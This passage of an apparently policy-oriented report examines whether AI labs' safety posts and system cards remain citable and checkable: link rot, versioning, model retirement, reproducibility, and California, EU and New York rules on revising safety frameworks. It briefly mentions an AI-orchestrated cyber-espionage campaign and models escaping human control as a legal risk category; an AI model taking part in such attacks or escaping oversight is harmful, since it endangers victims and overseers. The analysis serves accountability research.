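The 76% figure includes small changes. When Jones and colleagues accepted any page with a similarity score above 80, about 70% of the pages cited in 2012 by arXiv papers still passed three years later, as did about 60% of those cited in the other two collections. Nearly a third of the links went to home pages, which owners update often. The most popular was the home page of R, a statistics program, with 6,697 links. A dated research post should change less than a home page, so 76% is probably too high for lab posts.

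*Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) cites lower figures from a 2017 study of doctoral theses at a large university, which found that 23% of the references no longer worked and about half had drifted.

Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) covers the web at large. Pew sampled just under a million pages from Common Crawl's web archive, about 90,000 for each year from 2013 to 2023. By October 2023, 25% of the pages were gone, including 38% of those from 2013 and about one in five of those from 2021. Pew counted a page as gone only if the site returned one of nine error codes, and it did not look for pages whose text had changed.

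Two years later, the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) rechecked Pew's sample against the Wayback Machine. About half of the dead pages had a snapshot there, but only 38% of the dead pages from 2013 did. Coverage of the newest pages is overstated because the Archive has imported recent data from Common Crawl, the source of Pew's sample. In Pew's wider set of 5.4 million addresses, 18% still worked but had no snapshot, so their text would be lost if their owners removed them.

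Other samples give much worse results. *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2024) examined 27.3 million addresses that the Internet Archive first saved between 1996 and 2021, and found that only 35.3% still worked in 2023. Among the dead pages whose lifespan the team could estimate, the median was 8.8 years for home pages and 1.3 years for pages deeper in a site. Lab posts are all deeper pages, but the 1.3-year median covers only pages that had already died, so it doesn't predict how long a new post will last.

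Links in the New York Times decayed more slowly at first. In a study of the paper's links to specific pages on other sites, 6% of links from 2018 had stopped working, compared with 43% from 2008 and 72% from 1998 (figures reproduced in Price, 2021). Newspapers and scholars choose pages that seem worth citing, which may be why their links last longer than a sample of everything an archive has collected.

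### What applies to a lab's site

None of these studies singles out corporate research pages, and the articles that Klein and Jones examined stop in 2012, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Pew's study is the most useful here because it distinguishes pages lost along with their whole site (9% of its sample) from pages that disappeared from sites that still worked (16%). A lab's whole site is unlikely to vanish while the company is in business, so the second kind of loss matters more. The study of Times links, published in the Columbia Journalism Review, found that links to government sites rot faster than average, and gives the example of the White House site, which keeps its address while its structure and content change fundamentally. A lab that redesigns its site can break links in the same way.

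The labs have moved their pages a lot. OpenAI once published its posts at blog addresses and now keeps most of them in a section called "index". Some are elsewhere, such as its October 2025 report on malicious uses of its models, which *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) cites at an address in a "global-affairs" section. The full *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is on a separate site for deployment safety, where its heading has a publication date, 7 August 2025, but no version number. Google DeepMind has changed its domain, the part of the address that identifies the whole site, to one ending in ".google".

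Anthropic publishes its work on several sites. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks by an international group of experts, cites one Anthropic document on the site of the company's red team, which tests models by attacking them. It cites another, the full report on AI-orchestrated espionage, on a file server. That report's address includes a long code of letters and digits, which would not help readers find the file if Anthropic moved it.

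Readers can still find a page that has moved if its owner forwards the old address to the new one, but forwarding is unreliable. In June 2023, 40% of the addresses in Garg and colleagues' sample forwarded visitors. In September, about half of those still forwarding led to a working page and about half to an error. Even a working page may not contain the article, because many sites forward requests for a missing article to their home page. A link checker would count such an address as working even though the article is gone.

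As of October 2026, there is no known count of how many early lab safety posts still open at their original addresses. A researcher could easily make one. The addresses should come from the reference lists of papers written at the time, because a lab's current index lists only the pages it has kept. The researcher would record the date each address was checked and whether it led to the same text, a changed text, another page or an error. An early snapshot would be needed to tell whether the text had changed.

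Even a small sample could show whether most addresses still lead to the right article. If 27 of 30 did, the true share would probably be between 74% and 97%. A sample that small wouldn't show whether one lab maintains its addresses better than another.

### What a DOI would add

A DOI would keep citations working when a lab moves its pages, as OpenAI did from the blog to the index, as long as the lab updated the registered address. Jones and colleagues point out that academic publishers have a strong reason to keep addresses up to date, because they want people to use their collections, but that owners of ordinary websites typically have no such reason. A lab is somewhere in between, because it wants people to read and cite its research but makes its money from something else.

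If Anthropic had registered a DOI for its espionage page and then corrected the sentence about the speed of the attack, the DOI would have led to the old wording on the first day and the new wording on the second. Readers could cite either wording only if each version had its own DOI.

The poster version of *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024) shows what this could look like. Garg and colleagues deposited it in Zenodo, a public repository for research files. The entry is labelled "Version v1", has a full date and lists a hash for each of the two files. If the researchers found a mistake, they could deposit a second version with its own DOI and leave the first in place. The hashes use MD5, an older method that can reveal accidental changes but offers weak protection against deliberate forgery.

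Journals can also register the correction separately. Less than eight weeks after the paper by Jones and colleagues appeared, PLOS ONE published a *Correction* (2017) with its own date and DOI. It corrected two authors' affiliation and did not concern the findings.

A DOI doesn't mean that an archive has a copy, either. *Measuring data rot* describes a study by Eve of seven million articles, over a quarter of which did not appear to be in any archive. A lab that wanted its posts to outlast its website would have to deposit the files in an archive as well as register DOIs.

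### Distill and Papers with Code

The online journal Distill shows that an article's identifier, its host and an active editor are separate things. Distill gave its articles DOIs, and the articles remained available after the journal stopped accepting new work. Anthropic links to the series on neural networks that Distill published between March 2020 and April 2021 from the front page of its Transformer Circuits Thread.

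The DOIs lead to these articles as long as somebody pays for the site and keeps the registered addresses up to date. Neither task requires an editor, but issuing a correction does. If a reader found a serious error in a Distill article now, the link would still work, but it is unclear whether anyone would investigate and publish a notice.

Papers with Code, a site launched in 2018 that linked machine-learning papers to their software and reported results, went offline in mid-2025. Some of its contents, including old benchmark tables and leaderboards, are not fully recoverable, according to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026). The papers it listed still exist, but readers who follow a citation to one of its leaderboards may not find the page.

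Unlike Distill, the labs run their own sites and employ people who can correct a page within a day. Distill's articles still have identifiers that don't depend on how the site is organised, but most of the labs' posts don't.

### One title, two texts

Four publications from 2026 cite Anthropic's espionage report, and no two give the same details. They are *Sovereign by necessity?*, on export controls on AI; *Who Owns This Agent?*, on tracing AI agents to the people who run them; *How are AI agents used?*, a study of the software tools that agents use; and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

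| Citing work | Document cited | Publication date given | Access date given | Version or edit date | Archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sovereign by necessity?* | Web page | 13 November 2025 | None | None | None |
| *How are AI agents used?* | Web page | None | 21 February 2026 | None | None |
| *Who Owns This Agent?* | Web page | November 2025 | 29 April 2026 | None | None |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | PDF | 2025 | None | None | None |

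Anthropic corrected the page on 14 November 2025, so the two papers with access dates must refer to the corrected text. *Sovereign by necessity?* came out in August 2026 and very likely refers to the corrected text too. But the only date in its reference is 13 November, the one day on which the page had the error. A reader who used that date to identify the version would look for the uncorrected text.

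On 14 November, the New York Times and Fortune relied on different versions of this page. If both had cited it as "Anthropic, 13 November 2025", with the title and address, their references would have been identical. It is not known whether any two research papers have also relied on different versions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the PDF, while the other three cite the web page. Both documents have the same title, but Anthropic is blunter about Claude's mistakes in the PDF, so readers who follow different citations could come away with different ideas of how well the attackers' system worked.

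Copying mistakes can also break a web address. In a text version of *How are AI agents used?*, the address has curly brackets around the letters "A" and "I". Reference software often adds such brackets to keep capital letters in titles, and may have added them to the address here. If the published paper has them too, a reader who copies the address will probably get an error.

### A complete citation

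Anthropic's page is a good test for a model citation because it has an edit note. Someone who read the page on 7 October 2026 and saved a snapshot the same day could cite it like this:

> Anthropic. "Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign." Web page, not the PDF report of the same title. Published 13 November 2025; latest edit note dated 14 November 2025. Anthropic website, news section, page "disrupting-AI-espionage". Accessed 7 October 2026. Archived in the Wayback Machine, 7 October 2026.

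In a real reference list, the page's full URL would replace the description of its location, and the snapshot's full URL would follow the archive's name.

"Latest edit note" is more accurate than "last edited" because the citing author knows the date of the last change Anthropic announced but can't know whether there were others. For a page with no notice, the author can write "no version or edit date shown" so that later readers know the author checked.

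An access date narrows down which text the author read, but it only helps if somebody else saved a copy at about that time, and often nobody did. Garg and colleagues found that the typical address in their sample had seven snapshots over its whole history, and that the Internet Archive did not visit 83% of the addresses in 2021. In the study by Jones and colleagues, 18% of references had neither a live page nor a reliable snapshot.

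Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that authors save a snapshot of each page they cite and link to both the live page and the snapshot in the reference. *Going, Going, Still There*, an early article about WebCite, a service for archiving cited pages, had already argued that readers should ideally see exactly the version the author saw.

Labs could provide some of these citation details themselves. OpenAI's post on alignment midtraining ends with a ready-made reference, which is better than the model citation above in one respect: it credits the individual researchers, whereas the espionage page can only be credited to the company. OpenAI could improve the reference by replacing the month with a full date and adding a version number and an archived copy. Readers would still have to add the access date themselves.

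Labs are not unusual in this. The PDF of Pew's study of how often web addresses stop working (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024) names four authors, but the citation Pew recommends on the cover gives only the organisation, the month and the title, with no web address.

A full citation takes a few minutes longer to prepare, and some journals limit the length of references or impose a fixed format. If a reference has room for only one item beyond the usual author, title, date and address, it should be the address of a snapshot, which includes a date and leads to the text. For a PDF, the citing author can also record the file's hash in a note or an appendix.

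### When to cite the arXiv copy

Some lab research, such as Google DeepMind's paper on consistency training, is also on arXiv. The arXiv copy is usually better to cite, because arXiv numbers each version of a paper and keeps the earlier ones available. The citation should include the version number, because a link without it leads to the newest version, which may not be the one the citing author read.

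The lab's own page is the right source for anything that appears only there. For example, a lab may add results to its post after submitting the paper. Its summary for general readers may also make a stronger claim than the paper does, and criticism of that claim should cite the summary.

An author who has read the lab's page and wants to cite the arXiv copy should first check that the two agree. If both are full papers, the author can compare them the same way as two copies of a page. Differences in page numbers and reference style don't matter, but a different sample size, score or caveat does. The author needs to check charts and tables by eye. It also helps to check the dates, since a lab that revised its post in March may not have updated a paper it submitted in January.

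A short post about a long paper will never match it word for word, so the author only needs to find the quoted claim in the paper and check that the numbers and qualifications are the same. If the claim is missing from the paper or weaker there, the author should cite the lab's page, with a snapshot, and mention the difference.

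## Can a claim in an old post still be checked?

A good archived copy preserves the wording of a post. To check a claim in it, a reader also needs the model it describes and the prompts, data and code behind the result. If any of these is missing, the reader may be unable to test the claim.

Outsiders can no longer check one claim in OpenAI's GPT-4.5 system card by running the tests on the model. The first version of the card, which readers saved, includes the statement that GPT-4.5 did worse than three other OpenAI systems on most of the dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI scheduled the model's removal from its API, which lets other software use the model, for mid-July 2025, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI later set 27 June 2026 as the date for removing the model from ChatGPT.

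Test materials can disappear too. OpenAI plans to close two services for developers on 30 November 2026, one that stores reusable prompts and one that runs evaluations. Researchers who keep their only copy of a test on either service will lose part of the experiment unless they move that copy first.

Saved outputs can partly make up for a missing model. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, asked eight open models to pick out the rules and conditions in a set of prompts, and ranked them by how consistently they did so. Within ten weeks, four of the eight were no longer available from the service Sarkar had used, so nobody could repeat the study as designed. But Sarkar had kept 293 raw outputs and could still audit the ranking without querying any model again. The audit showed that two equally reasonable ways of merging repeated measurements gave different figures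 for four of the eight models and moved the overall result by seven percentage points.

### Is the model in use the one that the lab tested?

A model can also change while its name stays the same. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined how much outsiders can find out about such changes. They scored nine companies that offer their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 29 questions about topics such as version names, changelogs and retirement policies. They also scored seven hosts, which run other companies' models for customers, on a separate set of four questions.

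The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44%, and their scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The answers to particular questions are more useful than the totals. Cohere, for example, earned the highest percentage of the points available to it, although its terms prohibit outsiders from benchmarking its models.

| What an outsider can find | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
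| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 |
| A documented version name that users can pin | 5 |
| A list of which version each general name currently leads to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1, in part |
| A way to verify that the model being served is the one evaluated | 0 |

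Pinning a version means requesting one exact release that the company promises not to change. Without pinning, the same name may refer to a different model a few months later. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

Abraham and Bucknall also tried to trace each company's latest public safety evaluation to the model the company offers. They checked whether the company named the exact version tested, whether that version was still available through the API, and whether the methods were described in enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests. None of the nine companies met all three conditions. The paper doesn't break down the failures by condition, but eight companies did not name the exact version, so most failed the first.

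OpenAI's GPT-5 card is detailed, with safety scores reported over forty pages for systems it calls "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". But it doesn't explain how these systems relate to "gpt-5-2025-08-07", a dated version that developers can request through the API. Someone who got a different score from the dated version would not know whether their result contradicted the card.

Anthropic came closest to a complete chain. It states in the Claude Opus 4.7 card that it ran its evaluations on the final released model, which has a fixed name in the API. Abraham and Bucknall still gave Anthropic no credit for a verifiable link, because users have only the company's word that the name in an API reply matches the model that is running. That standard is stricter than the question in their appendix, which is whether someone could use public information to match the model to a published evaluation.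 Anthropic could arguably have passed under that wording.

One person did all the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score, but did not score the companies independently, so it is unclear how closely two raters would agree. The paper also gives two different counts for the companies that document behaviour changes in existing versions, three and four. Differences of a few points between companies therefore mean little. A low score doesn't show that a company changed its models secretly, since the scorecard measures only what outsiders can see.

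A stronger link is technically possible. Replicate, one of the hosts, identifies each version by a hash and keeps old versions available, so a tester can request the same one later. The tester still has to trust Replicate to run that version.

Contracts can also make a claim harder to check. By Abraham and Bucknall's count, six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in their terms. Cohere does so explicitly, while the other five have broader clauses about competing products, which might or might not apply to a safety researcher.

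### What happens when a lab retires a model?

The best figures on model retirement come from medicine. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched the abstracts of biomedical papers for the AI models researchers had used. They found 8,931 mentions of specific models in 5,242 papers. In 42% of the mentions, the company had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. The median time from publication to retirement was 538 days.

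Journal publication takes months, so a model should remain available for longer after a lab's own post than after one of these papers. However, the 42% is probably already too low. Wolfrath and colleagues treated GPT-4o, the second most common model in their data, as having no retirement date, but OpenAI has since announced that it will shut down two versions on 14 January 2027. The researchers used one of these versions to extract model names from the abstracts, although they ran it through Microsoft's Azure service, where the date may differ.

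Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and acknowledges in *Model deprecations* that researchers then lose access to the model for ongoing and comparative studies. The company retired Claude Opus 4, the model at the centre of the May 2025 dispute over safeguards, on 15 June 2026, so outsiders can no longer test how dangerous it was.

Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all its public models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other labs. With the weights, Anthropic could rerun an old experiment, but the promise doesn't give anyone else the right to.

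Anthropic has made one exception for outsiders. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service, and to developers on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company intends to grant these requests liberally. It does not commit to offering similar access to every future model, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to the number served.

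OpenAI gives longer notice before retiring a model, at least six months for most models and three for specialised variants, but as little as two weeks for previews. It plans to remove the dated GPT-5 version and o3 from the API on 11 December 2026. OpenAI used o3's failures to choose which SWE-bench Verified tasks to audit, so after that date outsiders won't be able to repeat the selection.

Under OpenAI's policy, some developers may be able to pay for continued access to a retired model by arranging it with the company's sales team. The policy includes nothing about researchers or preserving weights. When GPT-4 was leaving ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would keep the model's weights on "a special hard drive" for future historians, LatestLY reported. He was writing a farewell to that one model and set no terms for access.

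Google retired Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2025 and xAI retired Grok 3 in May 2026, according to Wolfrath and colleagues. It is unclear whether either company keeps the weights or lets researchers use them.

Cloud hosts sometimes keep offering a model for a while after its developer retires it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Repeating a test on a host's copy might not give the original result, because hosts can add their own filters or run a model at lower numerical precision.

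### A method that outsiders rebuilt

Interpretability researchers need to see inside a model, so access to a chatbot is not enough. In *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced Anthropic's method for following the steps by which a model reaches an answer. They trained a substitute for part of the model, called a cross-layer transcoder, which represents the model's activity as interpretable features, and then drew graphs of how these features combined to produce a particular word. They tested the method on a small 18-layer model and used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion article.

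To help others replicate the work, Anthropic shared guidance on building the transcoder, details of how it simplified the graphs, and the code for displaying them. It did not share the models, so Goodfire used GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, and wrote its own code for generating the graphs.

Goodfire chose a task that other researchers had already partly explained. GPT-2 is given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and should complete the year with two digits greater than 11. Earlier research had found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and favour later ones, so Goodfire could compare its findings with independent ones.

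The results partly matched those of the earlier study. Goodfire found interpretable features that favoured large numbers and, unexpectedly, some that tracked whether a number was odd or even. But unlike the neurons in the earlier study, which responded to the starting year, one of the most influential features promoted much the same numbers whatever the starting year. It could favour 62 even after a starting year of 90. Goodfire took such differences as a hint that transcoders may break down a model's computation in their own way.

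The replication shows that people outside Anthropic could build the method from its description and get sensible results on another model. It doesn't confirm what Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outsiders could never have checked Anthropic's account of Haiku's internal steps, because they could see only its answers, even before the model was retired on 19 February 2026. Anthropic could still check that account if it has kept the weights as promised.

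### A score from unreleased checkpoints

Outsiders can't reproduce some of the results in the Claude Opus 4.7 card, even while the model is in service. For some dangerous capabilities, Anthropic reports the highest score from several internal checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of development), including some without safeguards. This is one reason Abraham and Bucknall give Anthropic only partial credit for naming the version it tested.

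The reported number is the maximum across checkpoints, so it may not describe the model that people use. Reporting the maximum is still a sensible way to judge risk, because if the most capable checkpoint stays below a danger threshold, the released model probably does too. Anthropic also has an obvious reason not to share a version without safeguards.

Suppose the checkpoints scored 31%, 38% and 27%, and the last of these became the public model. The card would report the highest score, 38%. An outsider who tested the public model fairly and got 27% would not have found an error. A score well above 38% would be stronger evidence of one, because the public model's own score was among those the maximum was taken from. It couldn't score above 38% unless the outsider used a different or more effective test. So an outsider might discover that Anthropic had underestimated a capability, but couldn't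 show that it had overestimated one.

Even the tests that outsiders can run are less exact than they used to be. On Claude 4.7 and later models, Anthropic's API no longer lets users change the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Researchers often set it to zero to make answers more repeatable. With these models, they have to ask each question many times and compare averages instead.

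Opus 4.7 isn't on Anthropic's list of retired models, so a reader can still test how the public version behaves with its safeguards on, but has to trust Anthropic about the maximum scores. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of models that it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company. That promise might not cover a checkpoint that staff used only for testing.

### When a claim later looks wrong

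Suppose a lab reported that its model gave harmful answers in 2% of tests, and an outsider now gets 6%. The lab may have made a mistake. It may have since edited the post, or changed the model or its filters. The outsider may have used different prompts or graded the answers more strictly.

An outsider who repeats a lab's test and gets a different result can check an archived copy of the post from the day of publication to see whether the published figure has changed. Using a pinned version of the model makes it less likely that the model has changed, though the company could still have altered a filter. To tell a grading mistake from a difference between the two tests, the outsider needs the lab's original prompts and the answers it graded. If the lab has retired the model, the outsider can't repeat the test at all.

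Sarkar ran into this problem with his own research. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had returned nothing in 27 logged attempts, and he had concluded that it was inaccessible. He later suspected that his software had timed out too soon. By then the model had been retired, so he could not establish the cause and withdrew the claim. Sarkar had the code and logs behind his claim, but outsiders checking a lab's post usually don't have the lab's.

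Because of this uncertainty, a critic may accuse a lab of misreporting a result when the model has simply changed. A lab can also blame a real error on a later update, and nobody outside can prove otherwise. Often only the lab can settle the matter. According to Abraham and Bucknall, xAI did so in its Grok 4.1 model card by explicitly correcting an error in its earlier reporting.

A claim is also easier to check when the test materials are public. Because the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were open to inspection, outsiders could find faulty ones months before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Labs can't always publish their test materials, since questions about biological weapons may themselves be hazardous, and models may learn the answers to a public test.

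Naming the exact version takes almost no effort, and Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require it. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends that any study of a company's closed model also include at least one open model. If labs did this in their research posts, outsiders could rerun part of the experiment after the company retired the closed model. As with Goodfire's work on GPT-2, a successful rerun would support the method more than the original finding, because the two models may behave differently.

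## What does the law require when a lab changes a safety document?

California and the European Union require large AI developers to report some changes to their safety documents, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws cover safety frameworks, reports on particular models and reports of serious incidents. They don't require a lab to announce changes to an ordinary research post, although a California ban on misleading statements could apply to its claims.

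### California: a new text and a reason for it

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, defines these as companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

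The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires such a company to publish a safety framework on its website and follow it. If the company makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the act does not define "material modification", so the company first judges whether a change needs a justification. In March 2025, before the act was passed, Meta narrowed the scope of its framework by deleting "match or". The same edit would probably count as material today, but Meta could argue that the change was only stylistic.

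A lab can also apply a revised rule before anyone outside the company sees it. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic relaxed a security requirement eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. If SB 53 had been in force, Anthropic would have had until 13 June, three weeks after the release, to publish that change.

SB 53 regulates the publication of system cards but not later edits to them. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and a system card can serve as that report. If a lab now cut a sentence from a card, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5's, SB 53 would not normally require it to give notice. However, if the lab removes required information to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, it may have to describe the redaction and keep the full text for five years.

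Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They may amend a report when they learn more, but don't have to. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't compare them with what a lab writes about the same incident on its blog.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for large frontier developers. Only the state's Attorney General can sue.

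### The EU: a changelog for the regulator

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its Code of Practice is optional. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing the Code or in some other way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits companies that sign it to include a version number, a date and a changelog "describing how and why" the text changed whenever they update their safety frameworks. This covers small changes as well as material ones, so Google DeepMind's correction of a misspelt surname would have needed an entry, and re-uploading a changed framework under the same version number would break the rule. Companies also promise to give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, the full text within five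 business days of approving an update internally.

The Code also requires a Model Report, which resembles a system card but goes to the AI Office. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A company must update the report if it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because a serious incident has occurred or the risk assessment appears materially inaccurate. This is close to a duty to correct errors, and SB 53 imposes no such duty for system cards. The update needs its own changelog, and if the company has deliberately changed the model, it must finish updating the report before releasing the changed version.

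The AI Office may be the only body outside the company that sees a full changelog. Companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. They can also remove sensitive commercial information.

The Code is stricter than SB 53 about following up on incidents. A company has two to fifteen days to file a first report, depending on the harm. It must then update the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and file a final version within 60 days after that.

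Article 101 of the AI Act, rather than the Code, allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### New York: close to California's law

New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the act closely follows SB 53, with a few important differences. The act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

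*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that companies must update their frameworks every year, or sooner after a material modification. They must also publish a transparency report before deploying a new or modified model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts. It is unclear whether the amended act requires companies to keep old versions of their frameworks.

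| | California (SB 53) | EU (Code of Practice) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to a framework | New text and justification within 30 days, if material | Changelog, version number and date for any update | Update yearly, or sooner after a material modification |
| Change to a model report or system card | New report for a new or substantially modified model; no general rule on later edits | Update with a changelog if the safety case is materially undermined | New report for a new or modified model; rule on later edits not established |
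| Incident report | Within 15 days; amendments optional | Within 2 to 15 days; updates and a final report required | Not established |
| Who receives changes | The public for frameworks; a state office for incidents | The AI Office | Not established |
| What must be public | Framework, justification and transparency report | Summaries, where necessary | Transparency report; framework not established |
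| How long records are kept | Five years for text removed from a published document | Five years for incidents; ten years after release for model documentation | Not established |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million, then $3 million |

California's five-year rule covers redacted information, not old versions in general. The EU's ten-year rule covers detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards, which a company must give the AI Office on request. Neither rule requires a company to keep superseded frameworks on its website.

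### Can these laws reach a research post?

These rules cover frameworks, model reports and incident reports, so they don't require a lab to give notice when it edits a note on interpretability or a paper about a training method. They might require notice if the lab used a post to publish something the law requires, such as the justification for a new framework.

SB 53's ban on false statements is broader because it applies to any document, including a blog post. It forbids a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk its models pose or how it handles that risk. However, the act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a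 cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

A false claim that a monitor reliably stops models from escaping human control could therefore break the law. The ban doesn't cover the software error in Anthropic's 2021 paper on induction heads, because the paper wasn't about that kind of risk. It probably doesn't cover Anthropic's figure of "thousands of requests per second" either, since that figure described the speed of a past attack rather than the chance of a catastrophe.

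The ban also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which protects most honest mistakes at the time of publication. The act is less clear about a lab that later discovers a mistake and leaves the page up, because it prohibits making a false statement but has no rule on correcting one. A lab worried about liability has a reason to fix the mistake, but the ban doesn't require it to tell earlier readers.

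General consumer-protection law might also apply to a misleading post, especially one that a lab uses to sell a model. That would depend on whether the post deceived customers, and an unannounced edit wouldn't necessarily deceive them.

### A reason for a change is not a list of changes

Zhu argues that SB 53 requires the wrong information about changes to a safety framework. A company could loosen ten commitments and truthfully explain that its old safeguards had proved too rigid. Readers would know why the framework had changed but would have to compare the two versions to find the ten changes.

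The EU's rule is better on this point because a changelog has to describe how the text changed as well as why. Zhu still considers the rule too weak, since a company can name only the topic of a change, as Microsoft did when it mentioned its "update cadence" but not that reviews could be less frequent. The AI Office could interpret the rule more strictly, because companies agree under the Code to read its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. A vague entry works against that purpose by making it harder for a regulator to spot a weaker safeguard.

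Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change to a commitment and the direction of each change, in a form readers can check against the text. He says a redline would satisfy this automatically, but a redline doesn't state the direction of a change, so the company would need to add a short list that does.

Anthropic goes beyond SB 53 in its Frontier Compliance Framework by promising a changelog with justifications within thirty days of a material update. But readers can't check the existing changelog because Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier versions. A duty to list changes would work much better if labs also had to keep old versions public.

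Outsiders cannot always find an explanation for a revision, even with SB 53 in force. Zhu counted 44 material changes in xAI's revision of 30 June 2026, six months after the act took effect, but found no explanation for the revision. One change replaced a numerical limit for deploying xAI's systems (a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK) with a general promise to apply risk criteria. This doesn't establish that xAI broke the law, because Zhu's definition of a material change applies to single commitments, while the act refers to a modification of the whole framework. xAI may also have published a justification that Zhu did not find.

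### The case against a duty to list changes

The amount of work would depend on the size of the revision. By Zhu's count, one of Anthropic's revisions had five material changes and another had 86. Software can produce the redline, so most of the work would go into deciding which edits are material and whether each one strengthens or weakens a commitment. Zhu marked 54 changes as doing both. When two other Claude models checked his coding, their answers closely matched his on both materiality and direction. This suggests that clear written rules could keep the work manageable, although a company's lawyers would probably take longer than a model to decide whether a change weakens a commitment.

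A company could also comply without helping readers. Zhu warns that it might publish a redline that marks every edit but doesn't flag the material ones. Even in an honest list, readers can miss an important change among dozens of minor ones, and the dispute over ASL-4 showed that they do miss changelog entries. This is a good reason to keep California's justification duty alongside the list, since the company at least has to discuss the main changes in its justification.

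The more serious risk is that companies would promise less. It is harder to show that a vague commitment has been weakened, so a company that wanted to keep its lists of changes short could write vaguer frameworks. SB 53 requires large developers to have a framework, but it lets them choose most of the thresholds and safeguards.

No law requires labs to publish research posts, so if every edit to an informal note carried a legal duty, a lab might publish fewer notes or leave small errors uncorrected. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be, but it is a strong reason to limit the duty to documents that companies already have to produce. Zhu's proposal does this by attaching the list to existing publication duties.

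### Enforcement and the federal proposals

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, though SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gives 2027 as the starting year for models already on the market. It is unclear whether the Commission has acted on a framework revision, or whether California's Attorney General has brought a case under SB 53. METR (2025) offers an example framework for companies that want to satisfy both sets of rules, with separate sections for record keeping, public documentation and a changelog.

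The main proposal in Congress on model transparency is the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094). It would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) write rules on what developers disclose about their models, and would let the FTC accept a system card as compliance. The required information would include "past edits to such model", which could help outsiders detect unannounced model updates. That phrase covers changes to the model, not to its card, and the bill has no rule on revising a card after publication.

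The bill could still improve preservation, because the FTC would host a central website, outside the labs' control, with much the same information as the companies' own pages. The bill doesn't specify whether the FTC would keep earlier versions. If it didn't, its copy might change along with the lab's.

The bill was still in committee in early August, according to PolicySoup's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). It is unclear whether *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a separate House discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office in June, would require companies to announce revisions.

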